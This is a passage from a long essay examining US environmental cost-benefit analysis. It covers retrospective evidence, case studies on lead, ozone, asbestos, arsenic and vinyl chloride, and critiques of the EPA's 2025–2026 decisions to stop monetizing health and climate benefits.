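The other is the second phase of the sulfur dioxide program, in which power plants traded permits to pollute. Harrington and colleagues had used models from the late 1990s and listed the program's forecast cost as too high. Later researchers found that in 2002 almost a quarter of generating units had not chosen the cheapest way to comply, so Morgenstern lists the forecast as too low. Trading had also moved emissions toward the more crowded eastern states. The researchers estimated that this made health damage in 2002 several billion dollars worse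 than if each plant had kept to its own allowance.

Resources for the Future, the research organization behind these case studies, first planned to examine whole classes of rules so that nobody could pick convenient ones. The data were too poor, so it chose among researchers' proposals instead. Morgenstern quotes an earlier warning by the economists Robert Hahn and Paul Tetlock that academics may select rules likely to produce a publishable finding.

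### National totals and fine particles

The largest estimates of what regulation has achieved concern air pollution. EPA's *Retrospective Study* modeled the United States with and without the pollution programs the Clean Air Act had led to. It estimated that without them, 205,000 more Americans would have died early by 1990. EPA's *Benefits and Costs of the Clean Air Act 1990-2020* (2011) estimated that the law's 1990 amendments would prevent over 230,000 early deaths in 2020, and that benefits would exceed costs by more than 30 to 1.

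Both numbers come from models, and the first depends on a scenario in which states and cities also dropped the programs that the law had inspired. Some states and cities would probably have cleaned up their air anyway. A total also doesn't show whether each rule was worthwhile, because a law that returns $30 for every dollar could include some rules that cost more than they return.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) publishes the total estimated benefits and costs of major rules across the government. OMB (2005) put the yearly benefits of rules from the previous decade at $68 billion to $260 billion and the yearly costs at $35 billion to $39 billion. The report released in March 2016 put benefits at $216 billion to $812 billion and costs at $57 billion to $85 billion, according to Goodwin (2016), *18th Straight OMB Annual Report in a Row*, published by the Center for Progressive Reform.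 These reports mostly add up forecasts that agencies made before the rules took effect, so they cannot show whether the forecasts were right. They also leave out rules whose benefits nobody expressed in dollars.

Air quality rules supplied at least two-thirds of the measured benefits of all major federal regulation from 2006 to 2016. According to the Cato Institute, EPA rules accounted for at least 71 percent of the benefits in OMB's totals for that period, and air quality rules made up 95 percent of the EPA's share. Most of the benefits of air quality rules came from deaths avoided by reducing fine particle pollution.

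The national total thus depends heavily on one scientific estimate, the number of deaths these particles cause. If the air rules were worth half as much as agencies calculated, OMB's low estimate of $216 billion would fall to about $144 billion, still well above the highest cost estimate. The EPA has since stopped putting a dollar value on these health benefits (Milford 2026, *Counting the Benefits of Clean Air Regulations*).

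Fine particles are a real counterpart to the invented pollutant. If the estimates are roughly right, fine particles are the best example so far of Sunstein's claim that calculation can make a neglected harm visible, although economists could put a dollar value on the deaths only after epidemiologists had found them.

### The low measured benefits of clean water

Since 1960 Americans have spent over $1.9 trillion (in 2014 dollars) to reduce pollution in rivers, lakes and other surface waters, more than they have spent on air pollution. *The Low but Uncertain Measured Benefits of US Water Quality Policy* (Keiser, Kling and Shapiro, 2018) reviews 20 analyses of this spending. In the median analysis, each dollar of cost brought 37 cents of benefit. Only two analyses had benefits clearly above costs. One was for a rule with no estimated costs, and the Trump administration revised the other to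 exclude wetland benefits.

The contrast with other regulation also appears in OMB's figures for 112 major rules issued from 2002 to 2012, which Keiser and colleagues cite.

| Rules | Benefits per dollar of cost, low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| All 112 major rules | $3.50 | $12.30 |
| All EPA rules | $3.70 | $17.50 |
| Two drinking water rules | $5.30 | $14.80 |
| Six surface water rules | $0.05 | $0.06 |

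The analyses of surface water omit many benefits. For the median analysis to break even, the missing benefits would have to be worth about 1.7 times the measured ones. Benefits to coastal waters are unlikely to close that gap alone, since saltwater fishing and recreation made up only about 11 percent of total benefits in one analysis that included them. Many analyses also include the cost of removing toxic chemicals but not the benefit, and some omit groundwater, which provides over a third of the public water supply.

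Leaving out health benefits could make more difference. Health can account for more than 95 percent of the measured benefits of air rules, but it accounts for little or none of the benefits in the EPA's analyses of surface water. Analysts typically assume that treatment plants remove any dangerous pollution before people drink the water. If that is true, the omission hardly matters, but Keiser and colleagues think there is too little evidence to be sure.

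The other large gap is what people would pay to protect rivers they will never visit. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, a survey that included such values produced an estimate over a thousand times larger than one based on people's behavior. Including these values could easily make water rules pass a cost-benefit test, but the result would depend on contingent valuation, and people's survey answers may not reflect the size of the harm.

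Analysts may also have mismeasured the benefits they did include. An early study of a program that pays farmers to take land out of production estimated that its water benefits were smaller than its costs. When Keiser corrected for errors in the pollution data, among other problems, he found that the benefits might be twice the costs. Other errors may make water policy look better than it is. Analyses usually ignore that regulation can raise consumer prices by more than the cost of the equipment when a few companies dominate a market, and that it can worsen the economic damage done by existing taxes.

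Nobody knows whether current water rules are worth their cost. In a broader review, Keiser and Shapiro conclude that water pollution has fallen, partly because of federal laws, and that spending on drinking water has more favorable results than spending on rivers and lakes. Researchers generally believe that early water investments, made when some rivers still caught fire, were worthwhile. A low measured ratio of benefits to costs for later rules could mean that they do less good, because the early investments dealt with the worst pollution first, or that their benefits are harder to see.

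### Whether analysis changes rules

Accurate forecasts are of little use if officials ignore them. The Congressional Research Service's *Cost and Benefit Considerations in Clean Air Act Regulations* found that about half of the Clean Air Act's major grants of regulatory authority explicitly mention costs, while some key sections do not. Researchers can therefore ask whether officials weigh costs even where the law does not mention them.

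In *When Is a Life Too Costly to Save?*, George Van Houtven and Maureen Cropper (1996) estimated how the cost of a restriction and the number of cancer cases it would prevent affected EPA decisions on cancer-causing pesticides, asbestos and air pollutants. For example, if one more prevented case raised the chance of a ban as much as an extra $30 million in cost lowered it, the agency was acting as if preventing a case were worth $30 million. The values they inferred were tens of millions of dollars, well above what economists were finding in wage data. Keiser and colleagues cite the study as strong evidence that regulators compare costs and benefits even under laws that forbid it.

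The officials responded to costs, but they might have done so without a formal analysis, because companies would have told them about the costs anyway. A 1997 study by Richard Morgenstern and Marc Landy has the same problem. It found that agencies had made cost-saving changes while developing all 12 of the rules examined, but analysts may have suggested some of those changes and lobbyists others. When the EPA wrote limits on industrial water pollution in the 1970s, companies sent most of the comments, and the agency loosened its limits between drafts.

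Robert Hahn and Paul Tetlock (2008) reviewed the wider evidence in *Has Economic Analysis Improved Regulatory Decisions?* and found little sign that economic analysis had improved decisions much. The effect is hard to measure, partly because most major rules get an analysis, which leaves few similar rules without one for comparison. In *The triumph of regulatory politics*, Stuart Shapiro and John Morrall (2012) found that rules with more informative analyses did not have larger net benefits than rules with less informative ones, while rules that attracted few public comments tended to have high net benefits. This suggests that politics can outweigh analysis, but it does not prove that analysis is useless, because agencies may put the most work into analyzing their most controversial rules.

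### League tables of cost per life saved

If agencies all used the same value of a statistical life, they would stop tightening their rules at about the same cost per life saved. In 1986 Morrall, then an economist at OMB, published a table of 44 rules, which suggested that agencies were stopping at very different costs. The cost per life saved ranged from $100,000 to $72 billion, the highest being for a proposed limit on formaldehyde in workplaces. Tammy Tengs and colleagues (1995) collected estimates for 587 measures in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness*. The median cost per year of life saved was $19,000 for medical care and $2.8 million for controls on toxic substances. The $99 billion chloroform standard that Heinzerling and Ackerman criticized comes from this collection.

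In *Regulatory Costs of Mythic Proportions* (1998), Heinzerling had already traced the numbers in Morrall's table to their sources. She found that agencies had never put some of the most expensive rules into effect. Morrall had also replaced some of the agencies' risk estimates with lower ones and discounted future deaths at 10 percent a year.

Discounting matters most for cancer, which can take decades to develop. Suppose a rule costs $10 million now and prevents one death 20 years from now. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, that death counts as 0.15 of a death today, so the rule appears to cost $67 million per life saved. With a delay of 40 years, it appears to cost about $450 million. Rules that prevent car crashes save lives without this delay, so part of the apparent gap in cost per life saved between safety rules and controls on toxic substances comes from the choice of discount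 rate.

That choice cannot explain the whole range. The highest number in Morrall's table is 720,000 times the lowest, while discounting at 10 percent over 40 years changes a result by a factor of 45. Errors in forecasting compliance probably don't explain much of it either. If fewer companies obey a rule than expected, its cost and the number of lives it saves both fall, so the cost per life may hardly change. Risk estimates are a more likely source of large errors, because a rule that prevents almost no deaths has a very high cost per life saved at almost any total cost.

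Morrall published a new table in 2003 with 76 rules that agencies had issued, and the costs per life saved still varied enormously. This resolves the complaint about rules that never took effect, but not the one about benefits other than lives saved. For example, a rule that saves one life and restores a hundred rivers will look extravagant if the rivers are left out.

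## Rules on lead, ozone, asbestos, arsenic and vinyl chloride

Morrall's tables reduce each rule to one number. Following a few decisions from start to finish also shows who asked for the analysis, what it left out and whether officials used it.

### Lead in gasoline

Refiners began adding lead to gasoline in the 1920s because it cheaply stopped engines from knocking. Lead can harm children's ability to learn, but so can many other things, and for decades the industry answered worried doctors by demanding proof. In 1973 the EPA, without doing a cost-benefit analysis, ordered refiners to remove about 80 percent of the lead. The Reagan administration considered loosening the limits in 1982 but backed down after a public outcry (Ackerman, Heinzerling and Massey, *Applying Cost-Benefit to Past Decisions*, 2005).

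A year later Alvin Alm, the agency's deputy head, asked for an analysis of removing most of the remaining lead. A lobbyist for the ethanol industry, which hoped to sell refiners a substitute, had revived his interest with a remark. A lawyer for the Environmental Defense Fund also remembers suggesting the idea. According to one of the analysts, Alm wanted to show that economic analysis was more than "a sophisticated way of saying 'no'" to regulation.

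The analysts had unusually good data. A national health survey had measured lead in people's blood in the late 1970s, while the first cut in gasoline lead was taking effect, and the two had fallen together. Blood lead also rose each summer, when people drove more. In *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline*, Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues (1985) predicted that in 1986 a stricter limit would keep 172,000 children below the blood lead level at which doctors recommended follow-up. They valued this benefit at $3,500 per child, with $900 from avoided medical care and $2,600 from avoided extra schooling.

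| Effect in 1986 | Millions of 1983 dollars |
|---|---|
| Children's medical care and schooling | 600 |
| Less air pollution from cars with damaged catalytic converters | 222 |
| Less spending on car maintenance | 914 |
| Better fuel economy | 187 |
| Lower blood pressure in men | 5,897 |
| Extra refining cost | −608 |

Three-quarters of the rule's benefits came from lower blood pressure, mostly from avoided deaths, valued at $1 million each. The EPA did not rely on the blood pressure studies because they were too new. Without those benefits, the rule still had a net benefit of $1.3 billion. Drivers' savings on spark plugs, exhaust systems and oil changes were enough to cover the refining cost, so the rule would have passed a cost-benefit test even without putting a dollar value on a life or a child's health.

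The EPA chose the strictest limit the analysts had compared, cutting lead in gasoline from 1.10 grams per gallon to 0.10 by January 1986. According to the Environmental Defense Fund (2011), which had campaigned against lead, lead levels in American children's blood fell along with emissions. Schwartz and colleagues had also left lasting damage to children's minds out of their analysis. When the EPA later tightened its limit on lead in the air, it estimated a gain of about 400,000 IQ points across the population.

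### Chemicals that destroy ozone

Chlorofluorocarbons, which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. The main harm to people is skin cancer, spread across the world and over many decades. Two chemists published a warning in 1974, and the United States banned most spray cans that used the chemicals in 1978. Public interest faded until 1985, when British scientists reported that the ozone layer over Antarctica had thinned drastically.

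President Reagan's officials disagreed about whether to support a treaty limiting chemicals that deplete the ozone layer. The White House Council of Economic Advisers compared the costs and benefits and supported controls. Government estimates put the costs to the United States in the tens of billions of dollars and the benefits in the trillions, mostly from cancer deaths avoided. Many of those deaths would have occurred far in the future, so the total depended on the discount rate. But the benefits would still have exceeded the costs if analysts had overstated them tenfold. In 1987 the United States signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of the main chemicals. Later amendments phased out almost all production, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

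The analysis was probably not the main reason for the decision. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, had already accepted the need for international limits. Ackerman and colleagues also count the EPA's ozone rule among those for which the agency priced some benefits but decided on other grounds.

### The asbestos ban

Asbestos was not a neglected harm in the 1980s. Workers who breathed its dust were dying of lung cancer, mesothelioma (a cancer of the lining of the lungs) and asbestosis (scarring of the lungs). The EPA started work on a ban in 1979, and a panel it appointed reviewed more than a hundred studies. In 1989 the agency banned almost all asbestos products in stages. It estimated that the ban would save 202 lives over 13 years, or 148 after discounting, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million. That works out to $2.2 million to $5.4 million per life, within the $400,000 to $7 million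 range that the agency's guidelines suggested at the time.

Manufacturers sued, and in 1991 a federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, struck down most of the asbestos ban. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (Smith, 1991), the court considered each product separately, and some of the bans looked much worse than the average.

| Product | Lives saved in 13 years | Cost | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
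| Pipe | 3 | $128–227 million | $43–76 million |
| Shingles | 0.32 | $23–34 million | $72–106 million |
| Coatings | 3.33 | $46–181 million | $14–54 million |
| Paper | 0.60 | $4–5 million | $7–8 million |

Brakes and similar products accounted for nearly three-quarters of the lives the ban would save, at a fairly low cost per life. The court rejected that part of the ban as well, because the EPA had not studied whether asbestos-free brakes would cause more crashes. The agency had also declined to weigh the dangers of other substitutes. The most likely replacement for asbestos pipe was PVC, a plastic made from vinyl chloride, which causes cancer. In a separate proceeding, the EPA had estimated that PVC plants might cause up to 20 cancer deaths a year, far more than the pipe ban would prevent.

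The law required the EPA to choose the "least burdensome" rule that gave adequate protection. The agency had compared a ban with doing nothing further, but had never calculated what warning labels or stricter workplace controls would achieve. In this respect, Smith was asking for a more complete analysis. Nakayama (1992) praised the decision as an example of how courts can prevent wasteful regulation.

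The numbers in the table are still a poor basis for judging the ban. The EPA had counted only lives saved before 2000 and treated later ones as an unquantified extra benefit. Smith rightly objected that a 20-year-old worker would remain at risk for more than 30 years after 2000, but he then used the same short count to show that the costs were too high. A longer period would have added both costs and lives saved, and the opinion doesn't show whether the cost per life would have risen or fallen.

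The ban remained only for new uses of asbestos and a few products, including flooring felt and some kinds of paper. The court had noted that nearly all new cars already had disk brakes without asbestos, so for some products the ban would mainly have sped up a change already under way. The ruling may have done more harm by discouraging the EPA from acting on other chemicals than by lifting most of the ban. According to Rothschild (2024), people long considered the law ineffective after the EPA failed to ban asbestos.

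In 2016 Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement and told the EPA to judge whether a chemical's risk is unreasonable without considering costs. In 2024 the agency banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos that US companies still imported. The Fifth Circuit dismissed every challenge to that ban in November 2026 because none of the companies, unions or health groups had shown standing to sue, so it never considered whether the EPA had justified the ban (Judge Engelhardt, *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA*, 2026). Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, adds that asbestos left over from the past remains unregulated.

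### Arsenic in drinking water

Arsenic seeps into groundwater from rock and can cause cancer of the bladder, lungs and skin. In January 2001, the Clinton administration's EPA lowered the limit in drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10. It thought that large water systems could feasibly reach 3 parts per billion, but judged that the benefits of that limit would not justify the costs. The analysis therefore supported a stricter limit than the old one, but not as strict as a standard based only on feasibility.

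The EPA estimated that the new arsenic limit would cost about $206 million a year and bring $140 million to $198 million in annual benefits from preventing bladder and lung cancer. The agency also listed other possible effects, including skin cancer, diabetes and heart disease, but did not assign them a dollar value.

The Bush administration suspended the arsenic rule in March 2001, and the public was furious. In September a National Academy of Sciences panel concluded that the cancer risk was higher than the EPA had thought, and in October the administration kept the limit of 10 parts per billion.

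Sunstein concluded from this case that cost-benefit analysis often cannot identify one correct limit. He thought it was still useful for showing officials which choices are reasonable and which uncertainties matter, and that courts should let the EPA choose among the reasonable options. Heinzerling took the same numbers as evidence that the method had failed, because the close result depended on which diseases the agency could assign a dollar value. She also thought that people who were angry about arsenic in their water were not necessarily misjudging the risk.

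They agreed that the total could not decide the matter. Sunstein's lesson fits the episode a little better, because the Academy panel improved the most important estimate, the number of cancers. But the episode also suggests that a cost-benefit test with a strict cutoff would have been a bad way to decide, because the priced benefits fell slightly short of the costs and better science reversed that impression within months.

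Coplan (2018), in *The Missing Element of Environmental Cost-Benefit Analysis*, objects to balancing costs and benefits when the victims get no compensation. If it costs a company $2 to prevent $1 of harm to someone else, he argues, the expense does not justify letting the harm happen. This argument is strong against a polluter but weaker for natural arsenic, because the people who drink the water usually also pay for the filters, and in a small town the bill for each household can be high.

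### Three old decisions, recalculated

Supporters of cost-benefit analysis often cite the 1985 lead rule as proof that the method is not biased against regulation. Ackerman and colleagues responded by testing the method on three earlier decisions that they regard as successes. They reasoned that if the first environmental rules dealt with the easiest problems, those rules should pass a cost-benefit test comfortably. They concluded that the method "would have gotten the answer wrong in all three cases."

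Alan Carlin disputes much of this in *The New Challenge to Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2005). He was an economist at the EPA, and in the 1960s he had co-written one of the criticized analyses.

Ackerman and colleagues did not calculate a total for the first lead rule, issued in 1973. They argue that a cost-benefit analysis would have been impossible, because the blood survey came later and was informative only because the rule had already reduced lead in gasoline. Carlin replies that the EPA could have used reasonable assumptions, and that removing most of a pollutant is usually more cost-effective than removing the last part.

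Officials could have done a break-even analysis in 1973. The EPA expected the rule to cost less than a tenth of a cent per gallon, and Americans used roughly 100 billion gallons a year, so the cost was at most about $100 million a year. If protecting one child from harmful exposure was worth $1,000, the rule had to protect 100,000 children a year to break even, or about one in 170 of those under five. Officials could have debated whether that was plausible without knowing exactly how lead in gasoline affected lead in blood, but a president who insisted on proven benefits would still have rejected the rule.

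Ackerman and colleagues also point out that a hostile analyst could have made even the 1985 rule look worse. Lutter later proposed valuing lead reduction by what parents spend on a treatment that removes lead from children's blood, and found that the EPA might have overstated the benefits eightfold. Dividing the children's benefits in the 1985 analysis by eight, and leaving out the benefits from lower blood pressure, still gives a net benefit of about $790 million in 1986.

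**Dams in the Grand Canyon.** In the 1960s the federal Bureau of Reclamation wanted to build two hydroelectric dams in the Grand Canyon, one on each side of the national park. It counted the money saved by not building fossil fuel plants as a benefit, and estimated that the dams' benefits were 2.0 and 1.7 times their costs. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, led a large public campaign against the dams. Carlin and his colleague William Hoehn, of the RAND Corporation, compared the dams with nuclear plants instead. Nuclear power looked so cheap that the ratios fell to 0.95 and 0.86, and later revisions lowered them further. Opponents in Congress used these results, and the dams were defeated.

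Nobody had put a price on the canyon itself. Carlin and Hoehn assumed that nuclear plants would cost $665 per kilowatt to build, in 2003 dollars, but plants finished after 1982 averaged $4,586. Ackerman and colleagues conclude that the analysis saved the canyon by mistake and that realistic prices would have favored the dams.

Carlin answers that an analyst has to use the prices available at the time. In 1966 manufacturers were offering complete nuclear plants at a fixed price, so the buyer would not have paid for later increases. That defense is incomplete, because a cost-benefit analysis should also count the manufacturers' losses, and Carlin acknowledges that manufacturers had stopped offering fixed prices by the 1967 revision. But he is right that Ackerman and colleagues set out to test what analysts would have concluded at the time, and then used prices from years later.

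A defender of cost-benefit analysis could also count the value of preserving the canyon. Using RAND's estimate of construction costs and the Bureau's ratios, the dams' advantage over fossil fuel plants comes to very roughly $3 billion to $6 billion in 2003 dollars. A single payment of $50 to $110 from each American household at the time would have outweighed that advantage. Many households might have paid that to preserve the canyon, but the amount would have to come from a survey, and Ackerman and colleagues note that survey estimates for major national parks differ by a factor of almost 100. They also ask whether anyone who loves the canyon would accept flooding it because a study valued it at 20 percent less than the electricity.

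**Vinyl chloride at work.** In January 1974 the chemical company B.F. Goodrich announced that three of its workers had died of angiosarcoma of the liver, a cancer with only 20 to 30 cases a year nationwide. By the time OSHA issued its final rule that October, it knew of at least 13 cases among workers exposed to vinyl chloride. Industry had been limiting average exposure to 200 parts per million. OSHA cut the limit to 1 part per million, based on what it thought companies could achieve.

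Ackerman and colleagues estimated that OSHA would have expected the rule to cost about $200 million a year. They then calculated how many deaths it would have had to prevent each year to justify that cost. They did this with two values for each life: a modern value of a statistical life, converted to $1.81 million in 1974 prices, and the $200,000 that Ford used at about that time in its notorious analysis of the Pinto. The cancer takes about 20 years to develop, so they also discounted the deaths.

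| Discount rate for deaths | Deaths per year at $1.81 million each | Deaths per year at $200,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| None | 110 | 1,000 |
| 3% | 200 | 2,000 |
| 7% | 400 | 4,000 |
| 10% | 700 | 7,000 |

The industry employed about 7,000 people in the affected jobs. With Ford's value and a 10 percent discount rate, the rule would have had to save that many workers every year.

Carlin objects that the analysis spreads the cost of equipment over ten years at 12 percent interest but discounts deaths at other rates. This is a fair criticism, but the vinyl chloride rule still fails the cost-benefit test when the rates are made consistent. At 3 percent for both, the rule costs about $140 million a year and would have to prevent about 140 deaths a year to break even, with each death valued at $1.81 million before discounting. Researchers later recorded only 11 cases a year of the liver cancer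 linked to vinyl chloride. Carlin concedes that OSHA might well have found in 1974 that the rule's costs exceeded its benefits.

The vinyl chloride rule cost much less than expected. A 1978 study put the cost at $20 million a year, which would be justified by preventing 11 deaths without discounting, or 20 deaths at a 3 percent discount rate. Later research also linked vinyl chloride to other liver tumors and to damage elsewhere in the body. Carlin thinks an analysis with current data would probably favor the rule. That is likely, but if only the known liver cancers were counted, benefits and costs would be close, so the result depends on other diseases that Ackerman and colleagues did not count.

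Carlin's main defense of cost-benefit analysis is that it is only advice. OSHA could have read an unfavorable analysis and regulated anyway, knowing that it was taking a gamble. Ackerman and colleagues mostly object to requiring every rule to pass a cost-benefit test, and vinyl chloride is their best evidence against that requirement.

### How people chose the cases

The 1985 lead rule shows that cost-benefit analysis does not always favor industry, and the vinyl chloride case shows that a strict cost-benefit test could have blocked a rule that looks much better now. Neither case shows how often such outcomes occur.

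Ackerman and colleagues selected decisions that they already believed were right. Acting before the evidence is complete will always look wise when one studies only the dangers that proved real. A fair test would include scares like Alar, where precaution may have done very little good, and would set the method of calculation before anyone looked at the outcomes.

Supporters' collections have the same problem. The EPA once reviewed 15 of its own analyses, which had cost about $10 million in total, and claimed a return of 1,000 to 1. Most of that return came from the lead rule.

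Ackerman and colleagues also sorted the 12 rules in Morgenstern and Landy's study. Morgenstern had chosen these rules to show the value of the EPA's economic work. In four cases the agency put no dollar value on the benefits, and in four others it valued some of them but decided on other grounds. In two more, analysts finished only after the agency had decided. Comparing costs and benefits was crucial only for the last two, the 1985 rule on lead in gasoline and a rule on lead in drinking water. Some of the same analysts studied both, using much of the same data.

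Lead was easier to assess than most neglected harms because the government had already measured it in the blood of thousands of people. By contrast, when OSHA regulated vinyl chloride in 1974, nobody had located about three-quarters of the workers with the highest exposure.

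## What US agencies stopped counting in 2025 and 2026

Alvin Alm asked for the 1985 lead analysis because he wanted to show that economics could support regulation. Since 2025 the EPA's leaders have wanted to remove regulations, and they have changed what the agency's analyses count. People easily overlook the harm from fine particles and greenhouse gases, so 2025 and 2026 test whether cost-benefit analysis still keeps such harms from being neglected when the officials in charge would prefer not to have them estimated.

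### From a cost ledger to the repeals

Executive Order 14192, which President Trump signed on January 31, 2025, created accounts that record costs and savings but not benefits. The accounts include a new rule only if it is significant, but they include any repeal, however small, and any shortened form. OIRA chose these definitions partly to encourage agencies to remove small burdens as well as large ones.

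The order left the ordinary analysis of each rule in place, and for a while the EPA kept putting a dollar value on health effects. On June 11, 2025, it proposed to repeal the Biden administration's 2024 limits on carbon dioxide from power plants. It estimated that the repeal would cause a net loss of $110 billion, because dirtier air would cost the public $130 billion in health benefits. The Buckeye Institute's *Public Comment on U.S. EPA’s Proposed Repeal of Greenhouse Gas Standards* (2025), which supports the repeal, cites those figures and calls the result flawed. The agency put no dollar value on the damage from carbon dioxide, according to E&E News' *Zeldin says he’s saving industry*.

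On January 12, 2026, the EPA announced in its analysis of a gas turbine rule that it would no longer put a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone (date from Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker* (2026)). The Federal Register published the rule three days later. The agency would still estimate how many tons of pollution a rule adds or removes, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's advisory *Cost Benefit Analysis in Clean Air Act Rulemaking* (2026). An internal email applied the new wording to every proposal from the agency's air office, according to The New York Times' *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (2026).

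On February 12, 2026, the EPA rescinded its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare (the "endangerment finding"). The finding had required the agency to regulate vehicle emissions, and the EPA repealed all of its greenhouse gas standards for cars and trucks in the same rule. The repeal took effect on April 20.

On September 14, EPA Administrator Lee Zeldin signed a partial repeal of the 2024 limits for power plants. The same day, he proposed to repeal their remaining greenhouse gas rules, according to EPA's *Greenhouse Gas Standards and Guidelines for Fossil Fuel-Fired Power Plants*. Part of the final rule was due to take effect on November 16 (Jones 2026, *EPA Emissions Repeal*). In an October analysis of oil and gas wells, the EPA again reported the economic gain from looser standards in dollars and the extra pollution in tons.

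### The agency's reasons

In the turbine analysis, the EPA wrote that its old practice had given the public "a false sense of precision" about fine particles and ozone. It argued that their effects had become more uncertain as emissions fell, and that single estimates made the agency look better informed than it was. It said it would resume putting a dollar value on these effects once it had enough confidence in the modeling.

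The EPA has some reason to be cautious, because so much of the measured benefit of federal regulation depends on one estimate of how many people fine particles kill. But uncertainty about a number is a reason to publish a range. Suppose scientists think the invented pollutant kills between 20 and 180 people a year. Filters on the largest plants, which prevent half the deaths for $100 million a year, would save 10 to 90 lives a year, worth $100 million to $900 million. The filters would at least break even anywhere in that range, but an analysis that left the benefits blank would make them look like a $100 million loss.

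Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, point out that the agency had published such ranges for decades. Hubbell once led the EPA team that built its software for estimating the benefits of clean air, and the software routinely reports how uncertain its results are. Several panels of outside scientists had reviewed and supported the methods.

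Hubbell and Krupnick also found that the EPA did not hold its cost estimates to the same standard. In its turbine analysis, the agency spent six lines on uncertainty about costs and ended them by conceding that its estimates may be too high. Harrington and colleagues had found overestimated costs in about half the rules they checked. If uncertainty justified leaving out a number, the EPA would have had to leave out many of its cost estimates too.

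The EPA also doubted that cleaner air does measurable good in places that already meet the national standards. Hubbell and Krupnick answer that expert reviews have found no safe threshold for fine particles, and that some studies find a steeper effect at low concentrations. Its other objection was that most of the benefits of many rules came from reducing fine particles, even when the rules were meant to control something else. But OIRA asks agencies to count side effects, as the analysis of child safety seats on planes did, and side effects should count equally whether they prevent deaths or cause them.

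The EPA gave a different reason for ignoring the climate. It argued that repealing the vehicle standards would change global temperatures by less than the uncertainty in the estimate. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026), the agency also called the standards futile because they could have no material impact on climate change. In 2009 it had calculated that American vehicles produced about 4 percent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, more than all but a few countries emitted. Any single source of a global harm looks negligible on its own, just as a one-in-a-million risk looks negligible to one person.

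### The $1.3 trillion saving

In its *Fact Sheet* (2026), EPA said the vehicle repeal would save over $1.3 trillion from 2027 through 2055. About $1.1 trillion would come from cheaper vehicles, with savings of over $2,400 per vehicle, and the other $200 billion from people no longer having to buy chargers for electric cars. As McDonald (2026) pointed out in *EPA’s Misleading Claim of $1.3 Trillion in Deregulatory ‘Savings’*, the total leaves out every benefit of the standards, including the fuel that drivers would have saved.

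The agency's full analysis does subtract fuel and other running costs, and none of its four scenarios shows a net gain of $1.3 trillion. The results range from a net loss of $180 billion to a net gain of $920 billion. The loss comes from the scenario that uses the government's standard forecast of fuel prices and counts fuel costs over the whole period. In that scenario, the environmental group NRDC reports in *The EPA Uses Funny Math to Justify Its Repeal*, drivers and others pay an extra $1.47 trillion for fuel, maintenance, insurance and similar costs. In the other scenarios, the EPA assumed that oil would fall to $47 a barrel, stopped counting fuel costs after two and a half years, or did both.

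The Congressional Research Service compared these results with the EPA's 2024 analyses of the same standards. All figures in the table use a 3 percent discount rate.

| EPA analysis | Change in emissions, 2027–2055 (tons) | Net benefit claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Adopting standards for cars and lighter trucks (2024) | −7.2 billion | $2 trillion |
| Adopting standards for heavy trucks (2024) | −1.0 billion | $280 billion |
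| Repealing all of them (2026) | +8.3 billion | −$180 billion to $920 billion |

In 2024 the agency concluded that the country would gain from the standards. In 2026 it concluded, in three of four scenarios, that the country would gain from repealing them, even though it expected the repeal to add back almost exactly the emissions it had expected the standards to remove. Some of the change is legitimate. For example, Congress had since ended the tax credits for electric cars, which made the standards more expensive to meet. But the agency also left out of its 2026 totals the climate and health benefits it had included in 2024.

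The EPA still published the extra tons of emissions, so anyone can do a break-even analysis. Dividing $920 billion by 8.3 billion tons gives about $110 per ton. If the present value of the damage from each extra ton is higher than that, the repeal's costs exceed its benefits even in the agency's most favorable scenario, without counting any deaths from dirtier air.

### Outside recalculations

Economists at Resources for the Future, which had commissioned Morgenstern's case studies, built their own model of the car market. The organization's article series *Losing the Endangerment Finding* (2026) gives the results for cars and light trucks from 2026 to 2050, also at a 3 percent discount rate.

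| Effect of the repeal | Present value |
|---|---|
| Consumers, before fuel costs | +$717 billion |
| Extra fuel costs | −$887 billion |
| Manufacturers' profits | +$864 billion |
| Climate damage | −$1,400 billion |
| Total, after rounding | −$710 billion |

The series page gives a larger loss, more than $800 billion. Without the climate damage, drivers and manufacturers together would gain almost $700 billion from the repeal, so someone who valued that damage at less than half of the model's figure could still favor the repeal on these numbers. The economists had not yet included deaths from air pollution, which would make the repeal look worse.

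The EPA assumed that manufacturers would pass all their savings on to buyers. In the Resources for the Future model, they keep much of the money and cut the price of a gasoline car by about $1,800 rather than $2,400. Drivers would then spend more on extra fuel than they saved on cars.

The next largest disagreement is over fuel savings. The EPA argues that the standards push people into cars they don't like, and that this cancels out most of what they save on fuel. It therefore counts only the first two and a half years of savings, roughly a quarter of the total, and treats the other $665 billion as the cost of driving an unwanted car. Resources for the Future estimated that cost at $114 billion, based on what people buy.

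Both sides cite research on what buyers will pay for an efficient car. If people would pay $100 more for a car that saved them $100 in fuel, then a buyer who turned it down would probably have a good reason, such as the car's weaker engine. The EPA thinks buyers come close to this. But in a study the agency cited, the average buyer would pay only $54 for $100 of fuel savings, even when the cars were otherwise identical. The researchers complained in a public comment, Resources for the Future (2025), that the EPA had misread their work. If they are right, buyers neglect fuel costs because they arrive in small amounts over many years, and the EPA has treated this error as a preference. Sunstein wanted analysis to correct errors of this sort.

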